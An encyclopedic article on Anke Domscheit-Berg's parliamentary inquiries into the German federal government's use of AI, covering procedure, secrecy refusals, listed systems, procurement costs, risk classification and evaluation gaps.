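# Anke Domscheit-Berg's parliamentary questions on AI in the German federal administration

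## How the questions were put and what the government may refuse to answer

Federal authorities in Germany use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer questions about vehicle tax, sort images from mobile phones and estimate where asylum seekers come from, among other things. Much of the public record on these systems comes from a series of inquiries in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, between late 2021 and mid-2024. Members of the left-wing party Die Linke asked the federal government (Bundesregierung) which ministries and agencies use AI, who supplied it and how its risks had been assessed. The government's written replies included long tables of systems and, where it declined to answer, its reasons.

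Anke Domscheit-Berg led the series. She sat in the Bundestag for Die Linke from 2017 to 2025 and spoke for the party on digital policy. Her name comes first on all four main inquiries, followed by that of her colleague Petra Sitte.

### Two ways of questioning the government

A Kleine Anfrage ("small inquiry") is a list of written questions to the federal government. Under the rules of procedure at the time, it needed the backing of a parliamentary group or five per cent of the Bundestag's members. The government then had fourteen days to answer in writing, though the president of the Bundestag could extend the deadline in consultation with the questioners. One ministry answers for the whole government, and the Federal Ministry of Education and Research answered Domscheit-Berg's inquiries. The Bundestag publishes the inquiry and the answer as separate numbered documents called Drucksachen.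 Drucksache 20/430, for example, is document 430 of the 20th electoral term.

In practice the answers took longer than fourteen days. For the inquiries of July 2022, April 2023 and June 2024, exactly four weeks passed between the date on the inquiry's title page and the date of the ministry's letter. Even four weeks is not much time to survey every ministry and the agencies under it.

The written question (Schriftliche Frage) is a smaller instrument that any member could use alone, up to four times a month. The government was supposed to answer within a week. The answers appear in weekly collections. The Bundestag's *Schriftliche Fragen* (2024), for the week of 3 June, opens with an index of members and their question numbers.

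Domscheit-Berg used both written questions and Kleine Anfragen, and the government's later answers refer to earlier ones. Her written question 83 in Drucksache 20/1355 was about two planned bodies: BeKI, an advisory centre for AI in the administration, and ABOS, an office to assess algorithms used by security authorities. When she and her colleagues raised the same subject in a Kleine Anfrage in 2022, the government referred them to its earlier reply. In 2023 it referred them to both earlier replies, so the full answer to one question may be spread over three Drucksachen. On its tests of ChatGPT, it referred them to an answer it had given to another party, the AfD.

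### The inquiries from 2022 to 2024

The first inquiry, Drucksache 20/317, had only four numbered questions. Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues asked where the government used AI and automated decision-making, whether it had applied a risk-class model (a scheme that sorts systems by the harm they could do), who had developed the systems, and which research projects it supported. The government answered on 14 January 2022 in Drucksache 20/430, which also reprints the questioners' reasons. They objected to the common belief that technical systems are neutral and err less often than people, since training data often contain social prejudice. They also complained that the government had started AI projects before adopting an AI strategy and before the EU had agreed on any rules.

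Half a year later, Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues (2022) followed up with 24 questions in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung*, Drucksache 20/2693. They found the earlier replies on risk incomplete and partly irrelevant. They also asked about individual entries in the government's table, including image recognition at customs, chatbots, software for hand-luggage scanners and a program that reads the transcripts of asylum interviews. The Bundesregierung (2022) replied on 5 August in Drucksache 20/3020.

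In the next round, in April 2023, Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues widened their questions to include generative AI, AI in schools and universities, and energy use (*Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung*, Drucksache 20/6401). They argued that increasingly complex models need ever more computing power, so any calculation of costs and benefits should include energy consumption. They also argued that the government could set an example as a buyer by requiring manufacturers to state the energy use and emissions of their models. For each system, they asked for a list of the sustainability criteria that had counted in its selection, and an explicit statement if none had. The Bundesregierung answered on 17 May 2023 in Drucksache 20/6862.

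In June 2024, Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues added questions about the conditions under which companies train AI (*Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung*, Drucksache 20/11648). They asked whether the training of each system used copyrighted material, how the government checked that this was lawful, and whether the people who worked on the training received locally adequate wages and protection at work. They also asked whether Germany would get a public AI register like the Dutch one.

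Some of the new wording responds to earlier replies. The questioners asked "explicitly" what problem each system was meant to solve because the government had left that out in 2023. They also wanted it to name its risk-class model, not just refer to the AI Act, the EU regulation on AI. In their reading, the Act would leave systems already in use unregulated because it does not apply retroactively. The government answered on 4 July in Drucksache 20/12191 (Bundesregierung, 2024).

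| Inquiry | Answer | Date of answer | Numbered questions | Lettered sub-questions | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/317 | 20/430 | 14 January 2022 | 4 | 7 | Systems in use, risk-class models, suppliers, research projects |
| 20/2693 | 20/3020 | 5 August 2022 | 24 | 25 | Staff training, evaluation, secrecy of the first answer, briefing of committees |
| 20/6401 | 20/6862 | 17 May 2023 | 14 | 11 | Energy use, generative AI, schools and universities |
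| 20/11648 | 20/12191 | 4 July 2024 | 14 | 35 | Copyright, pay and safety of data workers, AI register |

The dates come from the title pages, which are more reliable than the preambles. In a 2024 preamble, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues dated their previous round of questions to January 2023, but they had submitted it in April.

The 2024 inquiry also came from a "Gruppe" and no longer from a "Fraktion" (a full parliamentary group). Müller (2023) reported in *Parlamentarisches zu Existenzsicherung*, a staff circular of 5 December, that Die Linke's Fraktion would dissolve the next day. The Bundestag can grant Gruppe status to members who are too few to form a Fraktion, and this Gruppe could still put Kleine Anfragen. In the next electoral term, Die Linke continued the series under Sonja Lemke.

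Domscheit-Berg and colleagues also counted Drucksachen 20/8495, 20/9419 and 20/9685 as part of the series. In 20/8495, a supplement to its answer of May 2023, the government released some of the information it had at first refused to give.

Drucksache 20/9419 of 17 November 2023, the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, concerns the migration office BAMF. Clara Bünger led this inquiry, and Bünger, Gohlke and colleagues had Domscheit-Berg among their signatories. They asked how often BAMF uses software to check the origin of asylum seekers, and how often the software is wrong. The interior ministry, which answered this time, gave figures for use:

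| Tool | Uses in 2022 | Uses in the first half of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect recognition | 29,632 | 22,947 |
| Name analysis | 27,385 | 16,654 |
| Reports from the data on applicants' phones | 6,486 | 9,625 |

The ministry was less forthcoming about errors. In 2022 the dialect software supported the applicant's account in 78 per cent of cases and did not in 22 per cent, but staff had entered these figures by hand and the ministry warned that they were of limited reliability. In tests the software recognised Arabic dialects correctly about 87 per cent of the time. The ministry nonetheless held that there was no "error rate" in the sense of the question, because the result is only one of many hints for the official who conducts the interview. The figures do not settle the questioners' main concern, because a disagreement between the software and the applicant does not show which was wrong.

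The same answer describes in some detail a program that looks for security-relevant passages in interview transcripts. The program searches for keywords and extracts a few sentences around each one. A language model then classifies each excerpt as relevant or not. If the model flags an excerpt, the caseworker receives an e-mail and decides whether to pass the matter on. A central unit checks the report before it goes to the police or the intelligence services. BAMF records no error rate for the program and does not tell applicants that it uses AI, only that it may pass on what they say.

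Drucksache 20/9685 most likely contains the answer to an inquiry that Petra Sitte led and Domscheit-Berg co-signed, since its subject and date fit. In November 2023 Sitte, Gohlke and colleagues asked about a planned "school cloud" in which AI would assess pupils and assign them exercises (*Beitrag der Bundesregierung am Einsatz von KI-Lernplattform in Bundesländern*). According to press reports, the federal government was to contribute 55 million euros. They asked which budget the money came from, what evidence there was that the software improves learning, and how the authorities would protect minors' data.

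### What the public and parliament may not see

The government can restrict access to its answers or refuse to give them. Answers classified VS-NfD ("for official use only"), the lowest German secrecy level, are kept in the Bundestag's parliamentary secretariat, where only authorised persons can read them. More sensitive answers can go to the Bundestag's secrecy office, the Geheimschutzstelle. If the government considers even that too dangerous, it refuses to answer and cites the Staatswohl, the welfare of the state. It treats this as a constitutional limit on members' constitutional right to ask questions.

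The whole of the first answer, including the harmless parts, was marked VS-NfD in January 2022, and a redacted version came out only after the parliamentary group asked for one. That summer, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues demanded an explanation. According to the federal government, the Bundestag's parliamentary secretariat had restricted the entire answer because some table rows were VS-NfD. The secretariat, it said, had also decided to black out those rows and release the rest. The government's own education and research ministry had marked the individual rows.

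The government withheld little in that first answer. It exempted the domestic intelligence service, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz (BfV), in two sentences citing the service's working methods and the Staatswohl (the welfare of the state). It listed several systems of the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and mentioned two more, which it declined to describe in order to protect their integrity.

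In May 2023 the federal government was much stricter. It declined to answer six of the fourteen questions for any federal police authority or intelligence service, "not even in classified form". The six questions covered the systems themselves, their risks, suppliers and evaluation, and research and funding. Only the agency that runs the radio network of the police and emergency services gave a classified answer. The government argued that even naming a manufacturer could lead people under observation to change how they communicate, and that it had no other means of replacing what it would then lose. It also ruled out the secrecy office because it could "under no circumstances" accept the risk of a leak. It added that its refusal should not be read as confirmation or denial.

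Four months later the government released much of this information after all. In Drucksache 20/8495 of 26 September 2023 (Bundesregierung, 2023), it listed 24 systems, 16 at the BKA and eight at the Federal Police, and classified some of the details as VS-NfD. It gave no reason for the change. The list includes the BKA's face recognition system. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the system returns candidates in order of similarity, and two trained experts check the result. The list also names manufacturers, including Cognitec for face recognition and Cellebrite for phone analysis.

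This is hard to reconcile with the government's reasoning in May, when it considered even a manufacturer's name too dangerous to disclose to the secrecy office. Parts of the refusal may still have been justified. The supplement leaves out the intelligence services, and the government still withheld nearly every detail about two BKA tools, which recognise weapons and fingerprint ridges, saying that publicity would make them much less useful. But much of what it had called too sensitive for any member of parliament later appeared on the Bundestag's website.

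Some gaps in the list have reasons other than state security. The BKA has no information on how the face recognition system was trained, because that is the manufacturer's trade secret. The risk class of a program that reads identity documents is missing because, according to the entry, staff absence prevented the data from being supplied.

In July 2024 the Bundesregierung again refused, now for eight of fourteen questions, though it made an exception for whatever details the answer itself contained. It set out its reasons at greater length than before:

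- **Methods.** Purpose, technique and type of result would together show how the services work. The government conceded that a purpose such as "image recognition" would surprise nobody, but in combination with the data and their origin it would reveal too much.
- **Data.** Anyone who knew where the data came from could falsify data before a service bought them, and so distort what the AI produces.
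- **Suppliers.** A hostile party could approach a manufacturer, smuggle in staff or attack its infrastructure in order to tamper with the product.
- **Evaluations.** These could disclose whom the services observe, and outside evaluators would themselves become targets for espionage.

The points about data and suppliers are the strongest, because they describe a specific attack and the information it requires. The point about methods is weaker on the government's own terms. If a system's purpose alone gives nothing away, the government could have stated it and withheld the rest, much as it had done for the two BKA tools in 2023. It replied, in effect, that whether a service uses or develops a given technology at all can be a secret. The refusal covers police authorities too, but the detailed reasons concern only the three intelligence services (the BfV, the foreign service BND and the military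 service MAD).

The government relied on two rulings of the Federal Constitutional Court. It cited the first, BVerfGE 124, 161 (2009), for the principle that it must look for ways to reconcile secrecy with parliament's claim to information, but need not disclose what evidently has to stay secret. In that case the court ruled against the government of the day, finding that it had violated the rights of Bundestag members by refusing, without sufficient reasons, to answer questions about intelligence gathering on members. This helps to explain why the refusals come with such long justifications. The second, BVerfGE 154, 152 (2020), concerns the BND's surveillance of foreign communications. The government cited it for the great constitutional weight of foreign intelligence, though the same judgment held the existing rules for that surveillance unconstitutional. Neither ruling concerns AI or settles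 how much a ministry must tell parliament about a piece of software.

Members who think a refusal unjustified can go to the Constitutional Court, as the questioners in the 2009 case did. Short of that, they depend on the committees that oversee the security authorities, some of which meet in secret. Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues therefore asked in 2022, 2023 and 2024 how often the government had briefed each of those committees on the security authorities' AI. Each time the government gave no number and replied with the same sentence, that it reports to the competent bodies "continuously and as the occasion arises". A count of briefings would expose no method or supplier, and the government never listed this question among those it had to refuse for the sake of the Staatswohl.

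## Which agencies use AI, for what, and how it was bought

### What the government counted

The government answered a narrower question than Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues had asked. From the first round on, it listed only cases in which authorities use AI "purposefully and explicitly" for automated decisions or pattern recognition. In 2023 it said that a complete list of AI components was impossible because so many products, such as firewalls, now contain some AI. In July 2024 it extended this exception to word processors and other office software. It also left out plans that were still only ideas or too early to describe.

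The questioners had already challenged this rule in 2022. In reply, the Bundesregierung said that it keeps no overview of how far staff use AI tools day to day, for instance to search the internet or explore data. The questioners also asked whether the government counted every automated system that can affect fundamental rights, health or safety. It replied only that it uses the definition of AI in its own AI strategy. Systems are therefore listed because of their technology, whatever their effect on people. The list includes a research institute's software for counting crabs, for example, but may leave out simple programs that have serious consequences.

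The questioners counted over 80 applications in the first list, from January 2022, and over 100 in the answers of 2023. The main table in the federal government's May 2023 answer has 95 entries, and the government disclosed another 24 police systems that September, bringing the total to 119. The July 2024 table has 212 numbered rows, one of them blank.

Not all of these applications were already in use, although the questioners described them that way. The questioners had also asked about planned uses, and the tables mix the two without a column for the status of each system. The wording of at least 45 of the 211 entries from 2024 points to a plan, prototype, pilot, feasibility study or research. The maritime agency BSH, for example, lists a program that finds stones on the seabed but is not yet in operation. Two BKA entries are studies of the benefits and misuse of ChatGPT and the image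 generator Midjourney. The real number is probably higher, since much of what the scientific institutes list is laboratory work, even where they do not call it research.

The entries also vary in how much they cover. The German Weather Service put its whole forecasting chain into one entry, while the Federal Police used six for phone and computer forensics, two of which are worded identically.

### Why the list more than doubled

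| Ministry, with its agencies | Entries in May 2023 | Entries in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic affairs | 25 | 44 |
| Interior | 11 | 40 |
| Agriculture | 15 | 35 |
| Transport and digital affairs | 14 | 30 |
| Finance | 4 | 17 |
| Environment | 3 | 11 |
| Development | 0 | 11 |
| Health | 12 | 8 |
| Labour | 3 | 5 |
| Education and research | 1 | 4 |
| Justice | 3 | 3 |
| Culture (Federal Archives) | 0 | 2 |
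| Foreign Office | 1 | 1 |
| Defence | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **95** | **211** |

Part of the rise comes from the government disclosing more. The 2024 table has 30 entries for the Federal Police and the BKA. Only one of them, for hand-luggage scanners, was in the May 2023 table, because the government then refused to answer for the police. The other 29 account for a quarter of the increase, so 119 is a fairer baseline for the 2024 figure than 95.

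Uneven reporting explains more of it. The customs administration has no entries in 2023 and ten in 2024, yet its chatbot for vehicle tax questions was running by August 2022. The Thünen Institute, which does research on forests and fisheries, had at least two projects in the first list, none in the second and eight in the third. It is unlikely that the institute stopped using AI for a year. The national metrology institute PTB went from no entries to eleven.

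Some entries from 2023 also disappeared in 2024. The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health institute, listed eight systems in 2023 and none in 2024. The defence ministry's three entries are gone too, as are a Foreign Office model for spotting crises early and the migration office's program for forecasting migration. The government did not comment on the gaps. It classified part of the 2024 answer VS-NfD, so some of these systems may be listed there, out of public view.

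The wording of the questions also changed. In 2024 the main question explicitly included generative AI, whereas in 2023 it was the subject of a separate question. About two dozen of the 2024 entries mention a large language model or another generative tool, compared with a handful the year before. Even if the new wording brought in all of these, it would explain less than a quarter of the increase. Some of the increase must also be real growth, because ChatGPT had been public for only half a year when the government answered in May 2023. The use of AI very probably grew between the two lists, but they can't be used to work out by how much.

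### What the systems do

Much of the list has little to do with citizens. The economics ministry has the most entries because of three scientific institutes, which account for 41 of its 44. Their programs predict groundwater levels, find defects in welds and locate earthquakes. At the agriculture ministry, four research institutes supply 31 of 35 entries, including programs that estimate the age of fish and detect stress in chickens.

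The administrative uses are fewer and mostly modest. When a citizen e-mails the Foreign Office, software categorises the message and sends a prepared reply with the most suitable published information. The software does not generate text, and staff answer any further questions themselves. The ministry introduced it because crises had increased the number of enquiries. The environment agency UBA uses a classifier to pick out projects for its database of environmental research. Staff previously checked more than 40,000 project applications a year by hand.

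At the patent office, one program proposes a class for each new application, another searches for similar earlier patents, and a third translates Asian patent documents into English. Examiners still do the legal assessment. The medicines agency BfArM has an early-warning system that looks for signs of drug shortages in the agency's shortage records and in market and trade data.

The Federal Central Tax Office's Xpider program affects individuals more directly. It searches the web for people and firms that trade online and estimates how likely a website is to be a business. The results go to the tax authorities of the German states, which collect VAT from online traders. A high estimate can bring a trader to the authorities' attention, but it is not a tax assessment.

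The labour ministry has a prototype that helps officials with a politically sensitive task, reviewing the comments that associations send in before a bill goes to parliament. It uses ChatGPT to extract the associations' demands and reasons into a Word or Excel overview, which officials then work with. Because the software runs on a contractor's server, the ministry feeds it only comments that are already online. A few units were testing it in 2024, with warnings about data protection and about the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The second warning matters because an official who reads only the overview will not notice an argument that the model left out.

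The education ministry, which drafted the government's answers to Domscheit-Berg, lists a tool that finds earlier Kleine Anfragen similar to a new one. The ministry explained that members of parliament often ask similar questions repeatedly, sometimes to different authorities.

The 2024 list also shows who some of the suppliers are. The economics ministry was testing a model from the German company Aleph Alpha for summarising documents. The BKA searches images with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to descriptions, and transcribes speech with software based on OpenAI's Whisper. Microsoft's Copilot also appears, although the government had said it could not fully list AI in office software.

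Agencies differed in how fully they answered. Domscheit-Berg explicitly asked what problem each system solves, but the development ministry left that column blank for all eleven of its entries, including a chatbot for questions about the EU's AI Act.

### The entries marked "fully automated"

For each system, the questioners asked whether a person or the machine takes the decision. In 2023 the agencies answered "yes" to full automation in 14 of 95 cases. None of these is a decision about an individual's rights or benefits:

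- **Chatbots (three entries).** They choose among answers that people have written.
- **Materials research (six entries).** One program chooses the settings for the next experiment. Another, still in development, is meant to judge whether a hydrogen tank can stay in operation.
- **Maps and earthquakes (three entries).** Two programs recognise land cover or objects in geographical data, and one produces earthquake reports.
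- **IT security news (one entry).** A program collects reports and social media posts and rates their relevance.
- **HIV research (one entry).** The Robert Koch Institute's software estimates from genetic data how long a person had been infected at the time of diagnosis.

The HIV program comes closest to individuals, but its result is an estimate and not a decision about the patient.

By 2024 the number had risen to 50, including all ten entries of the customs administration. Several of these do not fit the column heading. One is a pilot that rates reports of suspected money laundering. According to the same row, it is "not an automated procedure" and only supports the analyst. Three more programs look for suspicious aircraft, ships, containers or forged container seals, and each only proposes a check. Customs seems to have answered "yes" wherever the software produces its result without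 human help, even if an officer then decides what to do with it.

In one customs entry, a neural network determines whether two records in the security risk analysis belong to the same person. Customs gives the type of result as "decision" and mentions no human check. If the network wrongly merged two people's records, one could come under suspicion because of the other.

The second was still a plan in 2024. Customs wants to give every customs and tax declaration a risk score, based partly on the goods and partly on the people or firms involved. Officers would concentrate on high-risk cases, while another system could decide low-risk cases automatically. Although the scoring software would not formally decide anything, its score would in practice determine whether a person ever looks at a declaration, so how customs calculates it matters a great deal.

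### A system that returned as a plan

The January 2022 list included image recognition at customs, and the questioners asked about it that summer. The federal government said the software was meant to help officers find counterfeit goods. Brand owners supply customs with pictures of their products and of known fakes, which are kept in a database. Officers had to search it by hand, which was slow and error-prone. With the new software, an officer would photograph the goods and the program would suggest matching pictures and trademark rights. The officer would then decide whether the goods infringed those rights.

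Customs had finished a test version by August 2022 and concluded that it was unsuitable for live use. The government did not say why, and it did not separately answer the question of whether a risk assessment would take place before the software went into service.

The 2023 table does not mention the project. In 2024 customs listed a tool with much the same purpose, for recognising brand logos, under the heading "in future". Customs marked it as fully automated, although it will pass a recommendation to the officers. The idea appeared in two of the three lists but had never gone into regular service. Similarly, the baggage software in the first list had no certification in August 2022, and no airport was using it.

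### Who built the systems and what they cost

In the tables of May 2023, the agencies described 63 of the 95 systems as internal developments and 30 as external, and left two blank. The scientific institutes built most of theirs themselves. However, the agencies applied the categories inconsistently. The finance ministry called a system from ITZBund, the federal government's own IT centre, external, while the tax office called its ITZBund chatbots internal. The patent office and the labour ministry also described systems as internal when private companies had contracts for them worth millions or hundreds of thousands of euros.

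These are the largest sums that the Bundesregierung disclosed in that answer:

| System | Client | Contractor | Period | Cost in euros | Tender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide crisis forecasting | Defence ministry | IBM | 2020 | 26.95 million | No |
| Search for security-relevant passages in asylum interviews | Migration office (BAMF) | SVA, IBM | 2018–2021 | 18 million | Yes |
| Migration forecasting | Migration office (BAMF) | SVA | 2023 | 15 million (estimate) | No |
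| Patent classification and search | Patent office | Interface Projects | 2016 | 8.9 million | Yes |
| Land-cover analysis | Mapping agency (BKG) | DLR, the German Aerospace Center | 2021–2024 | 2.3 million | No |
| Chatbot and voicebot | Interior ministry | ITZBund | 2022–2023 | 1.4 million | No |
| Analysis of IT security reports | IT security agency (BSI) | Neofonie, deepset | from 2021 | 1 to 1.7 million | Yes |
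| Document search | Labour ministry | IntraFind | 2021–2024 | 0.9 million | Yes |

The first three contracts make up nearly four fifths of the total in the cost table, and all three concern security or migration. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the IBM sum covers hardware, project management and scientific support as well as the AI modules, while the 15 million euros for migration forecasting is an estimate of costs up to the end of development. Many other cells are empty. For the luggage scanners, the government explained that nobody reports the cost of individual components.

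The tax office bought Xpider from a company called entory in 2003. The civil protection office paid about 21,800 euros to set up and test a service that monitors social media for emergencies, and 11,424 euros a year after that. Some tools were free, including the translation software that the World Intellectual Property Organization gave the patent office fully trained. The materials institute BAM recorded a purchase of "several queries" from OpenAI for 100, without naming the currency.

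The agencies put 13 of the 30 external systems out to tender and did not do so for 14. They gave no answer for the other three. The questioners had asked for reasons wherever there was no tender, but the table has only a yes-or-no column on tendering. In some cases another column suggests the reason. The mapping agency and the armed forces' translation service ordered under framework contracts, which let an authority buy without a new tender, and free software needs no tender. For the defence ministry's crisis forecasting, the table lists orders under framework contracts as only one part of the package. For migration forecasting, there is no explanation in the table. Together, these two contracts are worth almost 42 million euros. Procurement law allows exceptions, so the missing reasons do not show that either award was improper, but parliament could not tell from the answer which exception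 applied.

### Energy, copyright and the pay of data workers

In 2023 most agencies replied that they had not considered sustainability criteria, had not recorded any or were not obliged to do so. The labour ministry was the clear exception. It included energy efficiency in its Europe-wide tender for the document search and counted it when scoring bids.

The tax office said its systems are in data centres that use only green electricity, and that new servers must meet the EU's ecodesign rules. Its IT provider measures monthly energy use for each data centre but not for each application. The patent office cannot separate the energy use of its AI from that of other programs on the same hardware. Without figures for each system, neither authority can include energy in a cost-benefit calculation, which the questioners had demanded.

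Other replies listed possible benefits of using AI but gave buyers no information about how much electricity the model needs. The materials institute wrote in three rows that it uses AI to support climate protection. The consumer protection and food safety office BVL gave "time saving" as a sustainability criterion for its literature search.

Copyright and the pay of data workers were the new subjects in the 2024 questions. On both, the Bundesregierung referred to its tables of individual systems. The main text of its answer contains no general rule requiring agencies to check either point before buying.

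The environment ministry planned to use a language model trained on data from the public internet. In the column on how the data were collected, it marked them as "freely usable", as did the labour ministry for its ChatGPT prototype. This label does not settle whether the data are protected by copyright, because a text that anyone can read online may still belong to its author. The environment ministry added that the staff introducing the model include people trained in copyright, and that it wants to become better at assessing the legal risks of AI models.

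## Risk assessment, evaluation and the bodies meant to oversee AI

Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues asked how much harm each system could do and whether anyone had checked. A risk-class model is meant to determine the level of potential harm before an authority starts using a system, and it attaches duties to each level. The class depends on the use as well as the technology. For example, a program that classifies texts can do little damage in a library catalogue, but a lot if it picks out people for the police.

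German expert bodies had recommended such models before the inquiries began. In 2019 the Data Ethics Commission, appointed by the federal government, proposed a five-level "criticality pyramid". Applications at the bottom need no special rules, and the state should ban those at the top. The Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI, made up of members of parliament and outside experts, published its final report in 2020. The questioners complained that the government had updated its AI strategy that December without adopting the two commissions' many recommendations for the public sector. In April 2021 the European Commission published its draft of the AI Act, which also has risk classes, so an agency that wanted a model in late 2021 had at least two to choose from.

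### The eight exceptions

In January 2022 the German federal government answered that agencies had not applied a risk-class model in "the great majority" of cases. It listed eight exceptions, several of which are not really exceptions.

The Robert Koch Institute gave its risk classes as "freshly infected" and "infected more than six months ago". These are categories of patients, presumably the output of its HIV program, and do not measure the harm the software could do if it were wrong. The radiation protection office BfS made the same mistake when it described its classes for the population's exposure and for the likelihood of high concentrations indoors, which rate the danger from radiation rather than from the program. Another entry explained its risk classes only as "derived empirically".

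The armed forces' medical service uses diagnostic and treatment software from several manufacturers, and the government said that each came with its own model. When the questioners asked which models, the government replied that it could give no details because the products were civilian and subject to the rules for civilian health care. It also did not say whether the defence ministry knew what data the manufacturers had used.

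The entry on hand-luggage scanners describes a real check, but the government contradicted itself about it. In January 2022 it said that the certification bodies use "risk-based" test methods. In August it said that they do not, because the software is frozen for certification and cannot learn afterwards. In May 2023 it again said that they use risk-based methods. The government also admitted that it did not know the data behind the software, but considered the scanners reliable because they have to meet a detection standard and lose their certificate if anyone changes them. This is a reasonable argument about detection, since a tester can measure how many weapons a frozen program finds without knowing how it was trained, but a detection test does not assign the software a risk class.

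Two more entries were classified VS-NfD, so the government gave no details. That leaves one public entry, number 76, with a model based on the draft AI Act. The questioners also asked whether a risk assessment had ever led an agency to decide against a system, and the government named no such case.

### The test phase

In their July 2022 follow-up, Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues asked the government why the respondents evidently knew neither the definition nor the significance of a risk-class model. The government replied that it knew both. The criticism is fair for the Robert Koch Institute and the BfS, but not for the government as a whole, since at least one agency had understood the question.

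The government's main defence was that the ministries were in a test phase, exploring what AI could do for them. It said that most systems were not fully automated and that AI was often only one component of a larger analysis. According to the government, the tests would show where risks arise that require a risk-class model, and developing suitable models was part of the test phase. A single model did not seem appropriate for now because the uses varied so much.

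This defence is partly reasonable for laboratory software, which made up much of the list, but it is weaker for systems that affect people. A program that only makes recommendations can still do harm if officials tend to follow them, so a system can still need a risk assessment even if it is not fully automated. Waiting for tests to show which systems need a risk model is also somewhat circular, because the model is meant to identify the risky ones. In the same answer, the government said it was using the draft AI Act as a guide, and that draft applies a single scheme to all kinds of uses.

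Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues asked about the test phase twice more. In May 2023 the Bundesregierung called it "ongoing" and gave one example of a result, a set of voluntary guidelines for using AI in the labour and social administration. In 2024 they split the question into five parts, asking what the tests had found, who was responsible for developing risk models, what the timetable was, what interim results there were, and whether agencies would have to use a model before introducing a new system.

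The Bundesregierung answered all five together in July 2024. It began with the "immense potential" of AI and the time that automation could save, then referred to its 2023 answer. It added that it was still evaluating what the AI Act's statutory risk classes would mean for the federal administration, but named no responsible office or date. By then the Act was about to supply a model by law, which was a good reason not to develop a separate federal one, but this does not explain why the government had no findings to report from two years of testing.

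### Risk classes and evaluations in the 2023 tables

The tables of May 2023 give a fuller picture than the eight exceptions, because the Bundesregierung included a column for the risk class under the draft AI Act. The agencies filled it in as follows:

| Entry in the risk column | Systems |
|---|---|
| Low or minimal risk | 45 |
| Another risk model or impact assessment | 8 |
| No model applied | 36 |
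| Blank | 6 |
| **Total** | **95** |

This was a clear improvement on 2022. The Robert Koch Institute now rated all its systems, including the HIV program, as low-risk. But the Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS) again gave risk classes for the population's exposure, this time explicitly to radon.

No agency rated any system as high-risk. That is plausible for most of the list, but some of the more sensitive systems had no rating. Agencies rated programs that forecast groundwater levels and compare the structure of chemicals, but not the migration office's search for security-relevant passages in asylum interviews. They also did not rate the civil protection office's monitoring of social media or a program at the export and economic control office BAFA that recommends a second look at the documents in an application. The number of rated systems is therefore a poor measure of how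 well the government had assessed the risky ones.

The "other" assessments vary widely. The patent office relied on data protection and IT security standards and on consulting its staff representatives. Neither covers what happens to an inventor if the software misses a similar patent. The IT security agency BSI argued that a human always makes the final decision, because its program only points to passages in a text.

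The labour ministry was the most thorough. It carried out a data protection impact assessment for its document search, applied the Data Ethics Commission's pyramid and classified the system under the draft AI Act. It then published the risk class in its service agreement on the software. So an agency could do all this with the models available in 2023, even for a low-risk search engine.

On evaluation, the agencies answered "yes" for 72 of the 95 systems and "no" for 22, and left one blank. But at least 15 of the 72 evaluations had not yet taken place or were unfinished. The hydrology institute BfG accounted for 11 of these, noting for each that the evaluation was still to come. The Foreign Office answered "yes" for its crisis forecasts and reported significantly better results than with simple rules, but wrote in the next column that there had been no formal evaluation so far.

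About 13 entries name published results, all of them for scientific tools such as the groundwater forecasts, whose developers had submitted papers to journals. The administrative systems have almost nothing comparable. Some agencies gave good reasons for this. The tax office did not publish its evaluation of Xpider, the program that looks for online traders, because website operators could use it to avoid detection. Other explanations are thin:

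- The defence ministry summed up the evaluation of its crisis forecasting as "internal, positive". It had not published the results because they had "no relevance".
- BAFA considered separate evaluations unnecessary because it had tested its two systems on delivery and was constantly developing them.
- The BSI continuously evaluated a program that rates security news, but did not document the results.

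Most of the evaluations the agencies described concern technical performance or usefulness to staff. The patent office, for example, compared its software with existing systems and found that automatic classification speeds up the work. None of the explanations in the evaluation table mentions discrimination or bias. The questioners had complained that the government used AI without systematic risk assessment, protection against discrimination or evaluation of its effects on fundamental rights. The table supports them on discrimination and fundamental rights, but not the broader impression that agencies introduced their systems without any testing.

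### Chatbots in use before their evaluation

In August 2022 the Bundesregierung listed six chatbots that were already answering questions from the public, on subjects such as COVID-19, vehicle tax, Brexit and giving up smoking. There was also a "form bot" that helped people apply for a tax identification number. Nobody had evaluated the chatbots. The government still described them as pilots and promised to evaluate them at the end of the pilot phase.

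The risk was limited because the bots choose from answers that people have written. They can still choose the wrong one, and a citizen who relies on it may miss a deadline or pay too much. The questioners also asked whether civil society groups would be able to inspect the algorithms of form bots that affect people's legal claims. The government replied that no such form bots were in use and that its bots made no decisions. It did not say whether it would allow such inspections in future.

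Nine months later, the tax office still answered "no" to evaluation for its chatbot and form bot, as did the interior ministry for the shared programme behind the federal bots. The table has "yes" for another chatbot, intended to answer citizens' enquiries to the interior ministry, but the explanation given is that the ministry was planning an evaluation.

### The migration office's software

Of the systems on the list, an assessment matters most for the program that searches asylum interviews for security-relevant passages. A mistake could bring an asylum seeker to the attention of the police or the intelligence services, or cause officials to miss a real threat. The answers from 2022 and 2023 show fairly precisely what the migration office BAMF knew about the program.

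The questioners suspected that the program might also use data from applicants' phones or audio recordings, but the federal government said that the program processes only the written transcripts. According to the 2023 table, it assesses each excerpt of about five sentences without any other information about the case. It was trained on hand-labelled passages. BAMF decides what counts as security-relevant, and outside contractors implement its definition.

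Short passages limit the amount of personal data, but they also leave out context. An applicant who describes an armed group may have fled from it or fought for it, and five sentences may not show which. Much therefore depends on the caseworker who decides whether to report a flagged passage.

Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues asked how often hints from the software had led BAMF to pass information to the security authorities in the previous twelve months. The government had no figure, explaining that BAMF keeps no separate statistics because the program supplements the existing reporting procedure. Without them, nobody can tell whether the software leads to more reports, or whether the reports it prompts prove unfounded more often than those caseworkers make on their own.

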